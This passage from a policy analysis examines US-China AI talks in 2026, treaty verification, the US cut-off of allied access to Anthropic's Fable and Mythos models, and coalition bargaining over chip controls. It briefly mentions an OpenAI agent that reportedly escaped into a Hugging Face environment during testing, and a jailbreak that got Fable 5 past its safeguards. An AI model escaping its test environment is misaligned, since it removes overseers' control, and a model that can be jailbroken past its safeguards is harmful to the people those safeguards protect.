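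In November 2024, at their last meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This looks more like a Chinese concession than any other result so far, because the United States had asked for it. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. But there is no sign that China had planned to let AI make that decision, or that the United States offered chips or anything else in return. Two countries with equally good AI would have had the same reasons to make this commitment.

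The pledge also does not cover most military uses of AI. An early-warning system could use AI to identify incoming missiles without breaking the pledge, even if a president had only minutes to question the result. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and would prefer that the two sides agree on red lines.

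### The channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a new government dialogue on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leading AI powers needed to work together (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*).

The timing is the best evidence that the American lead helped. Anthropic had released its Mythos model in April, and Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, wrote that its hacking ability heightened official concern in both countries. This fits McGuire's view that China will negotiate once American AI frightens it. But Mythos worried American officials too, and Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Americans were negotiating from weakness and wanted AI on the agenda because they feared China was pulling ahead.

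*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Bessent was to lead the first round of US-China talks on AI safety in mid-September. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that security experts from both countries wanted more, including red lines around nuclear systems and human control over major cyberattacks.

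On the day of the Washington summit, Trump said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that officials were nonetheless discussing guardrails.

The White House then announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

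A communication channel between the United States and China is worth having whichever country is ahead in AI, because it makes an accidental conflict less likely. The benefit to each country outweighs the effort of running the channel, and a larger American lead would hardly change either. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that two powers that distrust each other could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation, which would hurt both.

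The channel's value depends on details that neither government has supplied. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knows which incidents the channel covers or what each side must tell the other. Tsinghua CISS mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped into a Hugging Face environment during testing. Both companies are American, so the U.S. government might see no reason to tell China, though another agent could escape into a Chinese network.

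The receiver would also have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had launched a cyberattack on purpose would call it an accident too. The channel would be much more useful if the sender had to supply evidence that the receiver could check, such as the agent's logs.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Nine days before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump was vaguer afterwards, telling NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

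The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that picked its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves 100 targets an hour could count as involved with only 36 seconds for each. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

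The Chinese account is different. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, an official Xinhua report (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The report mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. In it, Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence" and only Trump speaks of "super intelligence", although the White House had said in September that both leaders would use the new term. Official summaries leave a lot out, so these omissions don't amount to a denial. But if Beijing had wanted others to hold it to a promise about military AI, it would probably have published one.

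Xi had already said in July that AI must always remain under human control, so he gave up nothing by repeating it to Trump. Bessent himself said the military promise had "nothing to do with competition".

Trump told the other leaders at the APEC summit that he would not accept limits on AI. He said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle AI, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation, which is closer to the position of his science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Kratsios wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Either wording rules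 out a treaty that limits frontier models.

The talks are a poor test of what a lead can win. The United States has asked for warnings and statements of principle, and has got them. It has not asked China to stop building anything, because it does not want to stop either.

### What inspectors could check

If a later president did want a binding limit, each country would need a way to verify the other's compliance, which is much easier for some limits than for others.

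| What a treaty might limit | What inspectors could examine | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | Factory and sales records; counts inside data centres | Chips smuggled in before the count |
| Size of training runs | Power use and cooling; monitoring equipment on site | Small hidden sites |
| Research on better algorithms | Publications; interviews with staff | Almost everything, since a new method fits in a short file |
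| How a country uses its models | Tests of released models | Private versions, later updates and military use |

An agreement could limit training runs, and large runs are hard to hide. Completing a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100s, each running at 40 percent of its top speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling, they would need 45 megawatts of power. Epoch AI's researchers used satellite pictures of cooling fans to work out which buildings at Huawei's Horinger site were running, without asking anyone's permission.

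The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted caps training runs at 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size needs only about 320 chips, which would fit in an ordinary office building, and half a megawatt, as much power as a few hundred American homes use. A high limit is fairly easy to check because exceeding it takes many more chips and much more power, but the limit may not stay high. As training methods improved, the two countries would have to keep lowering it to keep the same abilities out of reach, and each reduction would make it harder to police.

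Satellites can't show what a data centre's chips are doing, because a data centre that is training a new model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to go inside or rely on features built into the chips. American companies would have to let Chinese inspectors in too, and both countries would worry about spies.

Export controls have made the already difficult task of counting China's chips harder. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 differ by enough chips for about 40 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include chips that American law forbade China to buy, and Beijing would expect Washington to use the list to find the smugglers. The United States would give up fairly little by granting an amnesty for chips already in China, and an amnesty might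 be necessary before any count could begin.

Limits on use are the hardest to enforce. Nobody outside a military can tell whether an officer weighed an AI system's advice or simply approved it. For civilian models, the Carnegie Endowment compares safety tests to pre-sale crash tests for cars, but notes that developers keep updating models after release and users keep discovering new abilities. A certificate for one version is therefore weak evidence that the version people are using six months later is safe.

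### Whether safety talks help China catch up

The Carnegie Endowment would start with a narrow conversation about how to evaluate models for extreme risks. But American officials have a reason to be careful about what they share. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, argues that many techniques for making AI safer also make it more capable.

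For example, developers use human ratings of a model's answers to train it to behave well, but the same method can teach it to follow Communist Party ideology. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases led to designs that need less computing power, which would be especially useful to companies short of chips. Tests for hacking ability can also be used as training material. This last risk matters for the exchange Bessent had in mind because Kimi K3, at least, was well behind the best American models at hacking.

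Helping China make its AI safer could backfire even if the help did not make the AI more capable, because China might put AI into more weapons once it trusted the technology more. RAND compares such help to giving a driver seatbelts and brakes, which may lead the driver to go faster. American officials similarly feared that if they shared the coded locks on nuclear weapons with Pakistan, Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness.

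The usual reply is that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND partly agrees but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That is a serious concern for a country whose models are only a few months ahead, but it is a reason to be selective about what to share rather than to stay out of talks. Two governments could agree on which abilities are dangerous and what test scores are too high while each keeps its own test questions secret.

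RAND regards such non-technical subjects as the safer choice, and thinks the United States might learn something from discussing them. In January 2025, when RAND wrote, all three of China's AI regulations already required companies to report some kinds of incident, while the US government was still working out how to do this. RAND also finds that contact between experts made it easier to share the nuclear locks with the Soviet Union later, and that a lack of contact made it harder to share them with China and Pakistan.

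China has its own reason to fear leaks. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior American export-control official in Beijing, told an audience in July 2026 that Washington should keep talking to China in order to see where Chinese AI is going. According to Chow, she also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. If Chinese officials assume that their counterparts think this way, they have good reason to send diplomats rather than engineers to safety talks.

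### Putting chips on the table

Brookings would keep export controls, policy on open-weight models, and access to American models out of the dialogue. In its view, the talks should remain an exchange of technical practices, without negotiation.

China and the United States most need a warning channel when they are quarrelling about something else. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military talks with the United States and suspended talks on climate change. A warning channel that depended on chip sales could close in the same way during a dispute over chips.

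The disadvantage is that each side will then promise only what it already wants to do. Suppose China values the progress it would lose under a training limit at 12 and the protection it would gain from the limit at 8. The limit alone would leave China 4 worse off, so it would refuse. If the United States also offered chips worth 7 to China, China would come out 3 ahead and could sign. Mallaby's proposal to trade the chip controls for a safety pact follows this logic.

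Offering China chips in exchange for a promise to train less has a drawback, however, because China could use the chips for more training. Washington could reduce this risk by sending them only to data centres that inspectors may visit. China could then use the chips to run models, and the United States would get a first look inside the kind of building it most needs to inspect. It is doubtful that Beijing would accept, since it has already turned down H200s offered without an inspection requirement.

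Anthropic wants Washington to tighten chip controls on China and deepen safety talks with it at the same time. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, objects that the company hasn't explained how the talks would survive the tighter controls, and that accusing China of depending on theft and loopholes will make technical dialogue harder, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*.

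The talks have so far survived US pressure. In September the US government accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, and the two countries agreed on the incident channel later that month. In November the US restricted remote access to chips three days before Xi met Trump, who still talked about guardrails afterwards. This is good evidence that pressure doesn't stop China from making promises that require nothing of it. Triolo may still be right about more demanding cooperation, such as having engineers compare test results, which needs more trust.

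Whether to tie an agreement to chips should probably depend on how much China would give up by signing it. The warning channel and the nuclear pledge benefit both countries without further concessions, so tying them to chips only puts them at risk. A limit on training or release would require China to give something up, and Washington is unlikely to get one without offering something China values.

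### A first real concession

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. There they could improve the incident channel by defining an incident and setting a deadline for reporting one, such as 24 hours. That would require each government to disclose incidents it would rather hide, but it would not limit what anyone builds or releases.

A stricter agreement would bar developers from publishing a model's weights until testers from both governments had measured its hacking ability. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and a month later Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the model was about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. Such a rule would have delayed the release of the weights and might have prevented it. China would be giving up some of its main attraction to other countries, free models close to the frontier.

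Compliance would be simple to check, because anyone can see whether a model's weights are online. The United States would have to put its own open-weight models through the same tests. Its companies might accept this more easily than a limit on training, since their best models are closed.

Even then, the American lead might not be the cause, because Beijing was already moving toward keeping its most capable models closed. The evidence would be much stronger if Beijing had refused such a rule, Washington had offered something specific in return for accepting it, and Beijing had then held back a model that a Chinese company was ready to publish.

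## What happened when the United States cut off its allies' access to models

In June 2026 the United States made Anthropic, an American company, withdraw two models it had just released. Among foreign users, the order mostly affected people in friendly countries, because Anthropic already barred customers in China.

The dispute began with Mythos, a model whose hacking ability had worried officials in both Washington and Beijing that spring. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had a comparable model. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws within two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The 12 launch partners were all American, and access became a diplomatic matter when foreign governments soon wanted the same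 protection. On 2 June Anthropic said it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. After weeks of negotiation, it also agreed to give access to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts how that list damaged Anthropic's relations with Washington. The administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them foreign, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut the company off quickly when asked. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls.

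On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to everyone. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June.

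At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration had already spent hours asking. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

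| Period in 2026 | Fable (general use) | Mythos (fewer safeguards) |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Customers worldwide | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Listed American organisations and their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | Customers worldwide | American organisations, with foreign partners to follow |
| September (Mythos 5.1) | Customers worldwide | American organisations |
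| Late November (Mythos 5.2) | Customers worldwide | Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting |

### A letter to one company

Most export controls are published rules that apply to everyone who sells a given product. The Commerce Department instead used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for particular items. The department cited two powers in the letter, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

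The department had never applied these powers to a running model. Biden's unenforced chip rule of January 2025 would have controlled a model's weights, which someone could copy and take away. A Fable customer never receives the weights, and only sends questions to a data centre and gets answers back. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software remotely was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. The provision on military intelligence also names particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreigner.

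A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Washington withdrew the controls after 18 days, less time than courts usually need to decide such a question.

Using a letter instead of a published rule affects bargaining as well as law. Britain or Japan would have known from a published rule what they had to do to keep their access, as the Gulf states do from their chip agreements. The letter contained no conditions that an allied government could meet.

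### The government's case

Officials said Anthropic had left them no choice. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House also acted because it suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The group might have used Mythos for hacking or copied it through distillation. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

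Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but independent cybersecurity experts also thought its models were good, though not uniquely good, at finding flaws. However, a security researcher quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

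Neither of the government's reasons explains why it cut off allies. A jailbreak works as well for an American as for a foreigner, so banning foreigners would not have fixed the problem. Chinese access to Mythos would have been a reason to check who was using Mythos, but not to take Fable away from a company in London. Dean Ball, a former Trump official, pointed out to Kahn's readers that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China.

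AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) offers the plausible explanation that Washington may have wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone, Americans included, and export law was the tool available. The outcome of the dispute fits this account. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, computing power for testing and faster warnings about jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

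The cut-off won concessions from Anthropic, but not from US allies. Washington had asked the allies for nothing, and they could not end the ban by making concessions.

### What the allies asked for

Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying for a British exemption, but the White House reportedly said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain had a better claim than most because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted.

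The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised a "trusted partners" scheme with Lutnick, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). The scheme would have exempted a limited number of countries or companies from the ban so they could use the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

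Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued that broader access was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, asked for close coordination with Washington and said Europe had to catch up, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Politicians outside government were blunter. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said a nation that depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight", and his rival Gabriel Attal compared the ban to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

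Bracy reported in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that nearly 80 cybersecurity professionals had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the ban and to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process. They argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so the order took the best tools away from defenders while attackers kept improving. Within a week the letter had more than 100 signatories from the United States and allied countries.

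Allied leaders appealed to shared interests, though some of their countries controlled chokepoints in the AI supply chain. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* lists Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea among the states whose technology the supply chain needs. Yet in late June, while the ban was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains and minerals.

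### What became of the trusted-partners scheme

The leaders at the Evian summit asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study what frontier models might do to their economies, but they did not create the scheme. They agreed to share data and work toward common standards for testing AI, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026).

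Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observed that all of them were American. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

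After the controls ended on 30 June, foreign customers got Fable 5 back within a day, but Mythos took much longer. An EU spokesman said the next day that the bloc wanted to intensify talks with Anthropic about access and could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, in the meantime. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, an Emirati official said that trusted partners should help set the controls rather than have them imposed.

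In September the White House narrowed access again by asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said this was "because they're American companies" and that Washington wanted to secure its own systems first. News of the request came two days after Trump met Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, which lost the kind of early access it had in June.

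The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The report mentions no British concession. Britain may have persuaded Washington that its testers were useful, or the Americans may have finished their own review.

By early December no G7 list of trusted countries had appeared in public. Anthropic instead vets individual organisations, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one verification programme for security teams and another for life scientists. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. A foreign security agency that scans its own software with Mythos may therefore have to leave a record of the weaknesses it finds with an American company for a month. Anthropic is preparing an alternative that keeps the data on the customer's own systems.

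This gives some foreign organisations a way to use the model, but no government is guaranteed access. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, as Axios noted after the controls ended.

### What the allies did afterwards

Many of the measures that commentators describe as responses to the cut-off were under way before it happened.

| Measure | Timing | Link to the cut-off |
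|---|---|---|
| EU package to strengthen European chips, cloud services and AI | Early June | Came before it |
| Canada's AI strategy, which promises Canadians a choice of AI tools | Week of the order | Almost certainly written before it |
| France's domestic intelligence agency drops the American company Palantir for a French supplier | June | Unclear; the software analyses data and is not a frontier model |
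| British companies plan a "fully sovereign" frontier model | Around the time of the order | Unclear; an industry plan |
| EU joins Pax Silica | Late June | Moves closer to Washington during the ban |
| EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI | July | Came after it; seeks secure access to advanced AI |

The French intelligence contract is the strongest evidence that allies are changing suppliers, and Germany's domestic intelligence service has made a similar switch. But agencies rarely choose a supplier for sensitive data in a few weeks, so both agencies probably began choosing before June. The British plan, described in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, involves BAE Systems and other defence companies, and it will be stronger evidence once someone has paid for the computing power.

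The budgets are also hard to connect to the ban. Bitter writes that G7 members are directing hundreds of billions of dollars toward technological independence, but one programme named, the EU's InvestAI, dates from February 2025, and another, France's PROQCIMA, is for quantum computers. The EU had also scaled down its plans for very large AI data centres. Britain has a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya judges that no British model competes with Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of staying at the leading edge multiplies by two to three and a half each year, so a fixed fund covers a shrinking share.

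### Whether the cut-off weakened American leverage

Macron's warning implies that a supplier loses its leverage over allies by using it. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, goes further, writing that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. He thinks they won't find them in Europe, which leaves China. He gives no sales figures, and the German Marshall Fund found that trust between American and European cybersecurity professionals had held up.

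The main reply is that the allies had no better alternative. AI Frontiers argued a week into the ban that Europe had lost little, because most work did not need Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good. But GPT-5.5 was also American, and Washington could have restricted it with another letter. OpenAI did limit the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Building a European equivalent would be extremely expensive. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU renewed its request for Mythos a day after the ban ended, which suggests that distrust had not reduced demand.

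The reply is convincing about the summer of 2026, but allies can keep buying while American leverage declines. Suppose a cut-off would do an ally 40 units of harm. Before June, the ally estimates the chance of a cut-off at 20 percent if it refuses an American demand and 5 percent if it complies. Complying lowers the risk by 15 points, so the ally should concede up to 6 units. If the June order leads the ally to raise both estimates by 20 points, complying still lowers the risk by 15 points and is still worth 6 units, so Washington has gained no leverage by showing that it would cut off friends.

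However, the ally now has more reason to protect itself. Even if it complies, its expected loss has risen from 2 to 10. A fallback that halved the harm from a cut-off would have saved it 1 before June and would save it 5 now, so if the fallback costs 3, it has become worth buying. Once the ally has it, a cut-off would do only 20 units of harm, and the ally should concede no more than 3 to avoid one. This halves American leverage, even if the ally still buys as many American models as before.

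Allies have good reason to think that cooperation won't protect them, since Britain lost access in June and its testers lost it again in September. But there is little sign yet that allies have funded fallbacks that would substantially reduce the harm from another cutoff. Six months is a short time to judge, given that Europe took well over a decade to build Galileo, its alternative to the American GPS.

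The claim that using leverage on allies destroys it is therefore too strong, at least so far. But the order seems to have been a poor use of leverage, because it gave allies a reason to depend less on the United States without asking them for anything in return. If the ban had covered the same models but exempted Britain and the EU from the start, on published security conditions, Washington would have lost less trust and might have won better protection for the models.

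### Figures that would settle it

Total sales of American models can't show whether allies are hedging, because demand for AI is growing everywhere. If a country spends 100 on American models and 5 on a domestic fallback one year, then 150 and 25 the next, its American purchases rise by half even as the fallback's share of its spending rises from about 5 to 14 percent. To detect hedging, researchers would need quarterly spending by allied governments and large companies, split by the supplier's nationality, from at least a year before the order to two years after it.

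Comparing American suppliers would help show what worried foreign buyers. If Anthropic lost foreign customers to OpenAI and Google, buyers were probably worried about Anthropic's quarrels with the White House. If all three companies lost ground to Mistral, Cohere or Chinese open-weight models, and lost more abroad than in the United States, buyers were probably worried about the US government itself.

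Contracts would show hedging that sales figures miss. The useful details are how long new contracts run, whether they require notice before a suspension, and whether the customer has a second model installed and tested. Downloads of open-weight models are weak evidence, since anyone can download a model and never use it. The share of an agency's daily work that runs on such a model in its own data centre would be much better evidence. For budgets, the relevant figure is money that governments first committed after 12 June and have since spent.

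American leverage can be judged by what allies concede. In July, the EU told Washington that EU laws were "not up for negotiation" in their planned technology dialogue. If the EU later softened its AI rules in return for guaranteed access to Mythos, American leverage would have survived the cut-off. If Washington offered that guarantee and the EU turned it down because it had a working fallback, Macron's warning would look much stronger.

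## What coalition partners have demanded and received

The United States asked nothing of its allies when it cut off their access to two models in June 2026, but it does need their help to keep chipmaking machines out of China and to find minerals elsewhere. A partner can demand something in return for that help, and how much it gets depends mostly on whether the United States could manage without the help.

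### What a partner can expect

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a coalition produces. Let the members join one at a time, and credit each with the value it adds on arrival. That value depends on who has already joined, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. The result is the party's Shapley value:

party's share = sum of what it adds in each order ÷ number of orders

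Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It divides the whole value among the parties, gives equal shares to parties that contribute equally, gives nothing to a party that never adds value, and gives each party the same total whether the parties settle two projects together or separately.

Suppose a leader and two suppliers, A and B, can carry out a project worth 60. Whoever makes the project possible by joining gets credit for all 60.

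| Order of joining | Who gets the credit if all three are essential | Who gets the credit if either supplier would do |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, A, B | B | A |
| Leader, B, A | A | B |
| A, leader, B | B | Leader |
| A, B, leader | Leader | Leader |
| B, leader, A | A | Leader |
| B, A, leader | Leader | Leader |

If all three are essential, each gets the credit in two of the six orders and is due 20, or a third of the total. If the leader needs only one of the two suppliers, the leader gets the credit in four orders and is due 40, or two-thirds, while each supplier is due 10, or a sixth.

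Replaceable suppliers may get less than that if they undercut each other, as in the earlier electricity example. If they bargain as one party, they get 30 in total, or 15 each, and the leader gets the other 30.

An embargo can make otherwise replaceable suppliers necessary. ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan both make immersion lithography machines, which print circuits through a thin layer of water and are one generation older than EUV machines. A customer needs only one of the two companies, but a coalition that wants to keep these machines out of China needs both governments, since either could break the embargo. Each country's due share therefore rises from the sixth it would get for supplying the machines to a third for withholding them. Washington must also satisfy the government of every further country that learns to make the machines. With four such countries in total, the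 leader's share falls to a fifth.

### When the leader can go ahead alone

Shapley's calculation assumes that a party that stays out is no worse off than before. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that powerful states can often leave those who stay out worse off. A state has what he called "go-it-alone power" if it can proceed without the others and, by doing so, remove the status quo they preferred. He thought Mexico, for example, would have preferred that the United States and Canada had never signed their 1988 free-trade agreement. Once they had signed it, Mexico was better off inside a larger agreement than outside.

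Suppose a country earns 20 a year by selling equipment to China. The leader uses its own law to block some of those sales, which cuts the country's earnings to 8. If the country joins the restrictions and helps run them, it can protect enough business to earn 12. It should join, even though it ends up 8 worse off than before the leader acted. A partner's agreement to join is therefore weak evidence that the restrictions left it better off than before.

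### Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of American chipmaking equipment to China and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip plants without a licence. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make tools that almost every advanced plant uses, so Washington could do a lot of damage to Chinese chipmaking alone. But no American company makes advanced lithography machines, and Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with the American toolmakers in several other steps of chip production. If the Netherlands and Japan had kept selling, China could have bought much of what it needed, and American companies would have lost business to foreign rivals. Washington therefore wanted both governments to match its controls.

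The United States could have used its foreign direct product rule to force its allies to cooperate. Under the rule, it claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology. ASML's EUV machines, for example, use light sources from San Diego. But using the rule against allies would have given their companies a reason to stop buying American parts, so Washington negotiated instead.

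The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. The Netherlands had kept EUV lithography machines out of China since 2019, and on 1 September 2023 it began requiring export licences for the more advanced immersion lithography machines.

Both governments kept control of their own licensing, and neither named China in its rules. The Cairo Review wrote in 2025 that the American controls had drawn in both countries against their will. Both were still resisting restrictions based on how a customer would use the equipment, and limits on what their own citizens could work on.

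The Netherlands also gained time. Its new controls started almost 11 months after the American ones, and ASML could deliver some machines under existing licences until the end of 2023. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14 percent in 2022 to about 36 percent in 2024. Much of the increase came from older machines that the Dutch rules did not cover, so the delay explains only part of it. Still, the delay gave Chinese plants a long time to stock up, which weakened the controls for the whole coalition.

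In October 2023 the US government claimed authority over exports of two older ASML models to advanced Chinese plants, because the machines contained American parts. A year later the Dutch government introduced its own licence for the same models. ASML then applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government, which gave the Dutch back the right to decide on these exports but did not necessarily restore the sales.

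The clearest reward came in December 2024, when the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment and exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had comparable controls. It did not exempt South Korea, which had none. Governments could restrict their own companies or let Washington do it, which fits Gruber's account better than Shapley's. If the Dutch and Japanese had each received a Shapley share, a third of what the embargo was worth to the United States, they would probably have had some payment for lost sales. Their publicly known benefits were a smaller loss and more say over it.

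### The rule that ranked the world

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to set worldwide terms for AI chip exports with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework let 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, import advanced chips almost freely. It continued to shut out China, Russia and other countries subject to American arms embargoes. Most other countries could each import no more than the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027.

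The US government wanted the largest data centres to stay in the United States and its closest allies. It also wanted other countries to adopt its security rules, and it let them buy more chips if they did. A government that aligned its export controls with American ones could double its cap to 100,000 chips. A company that met American security standards could apply for about 320,000 over two years. Orders of up to 1,700 chips did not count toward the cap.

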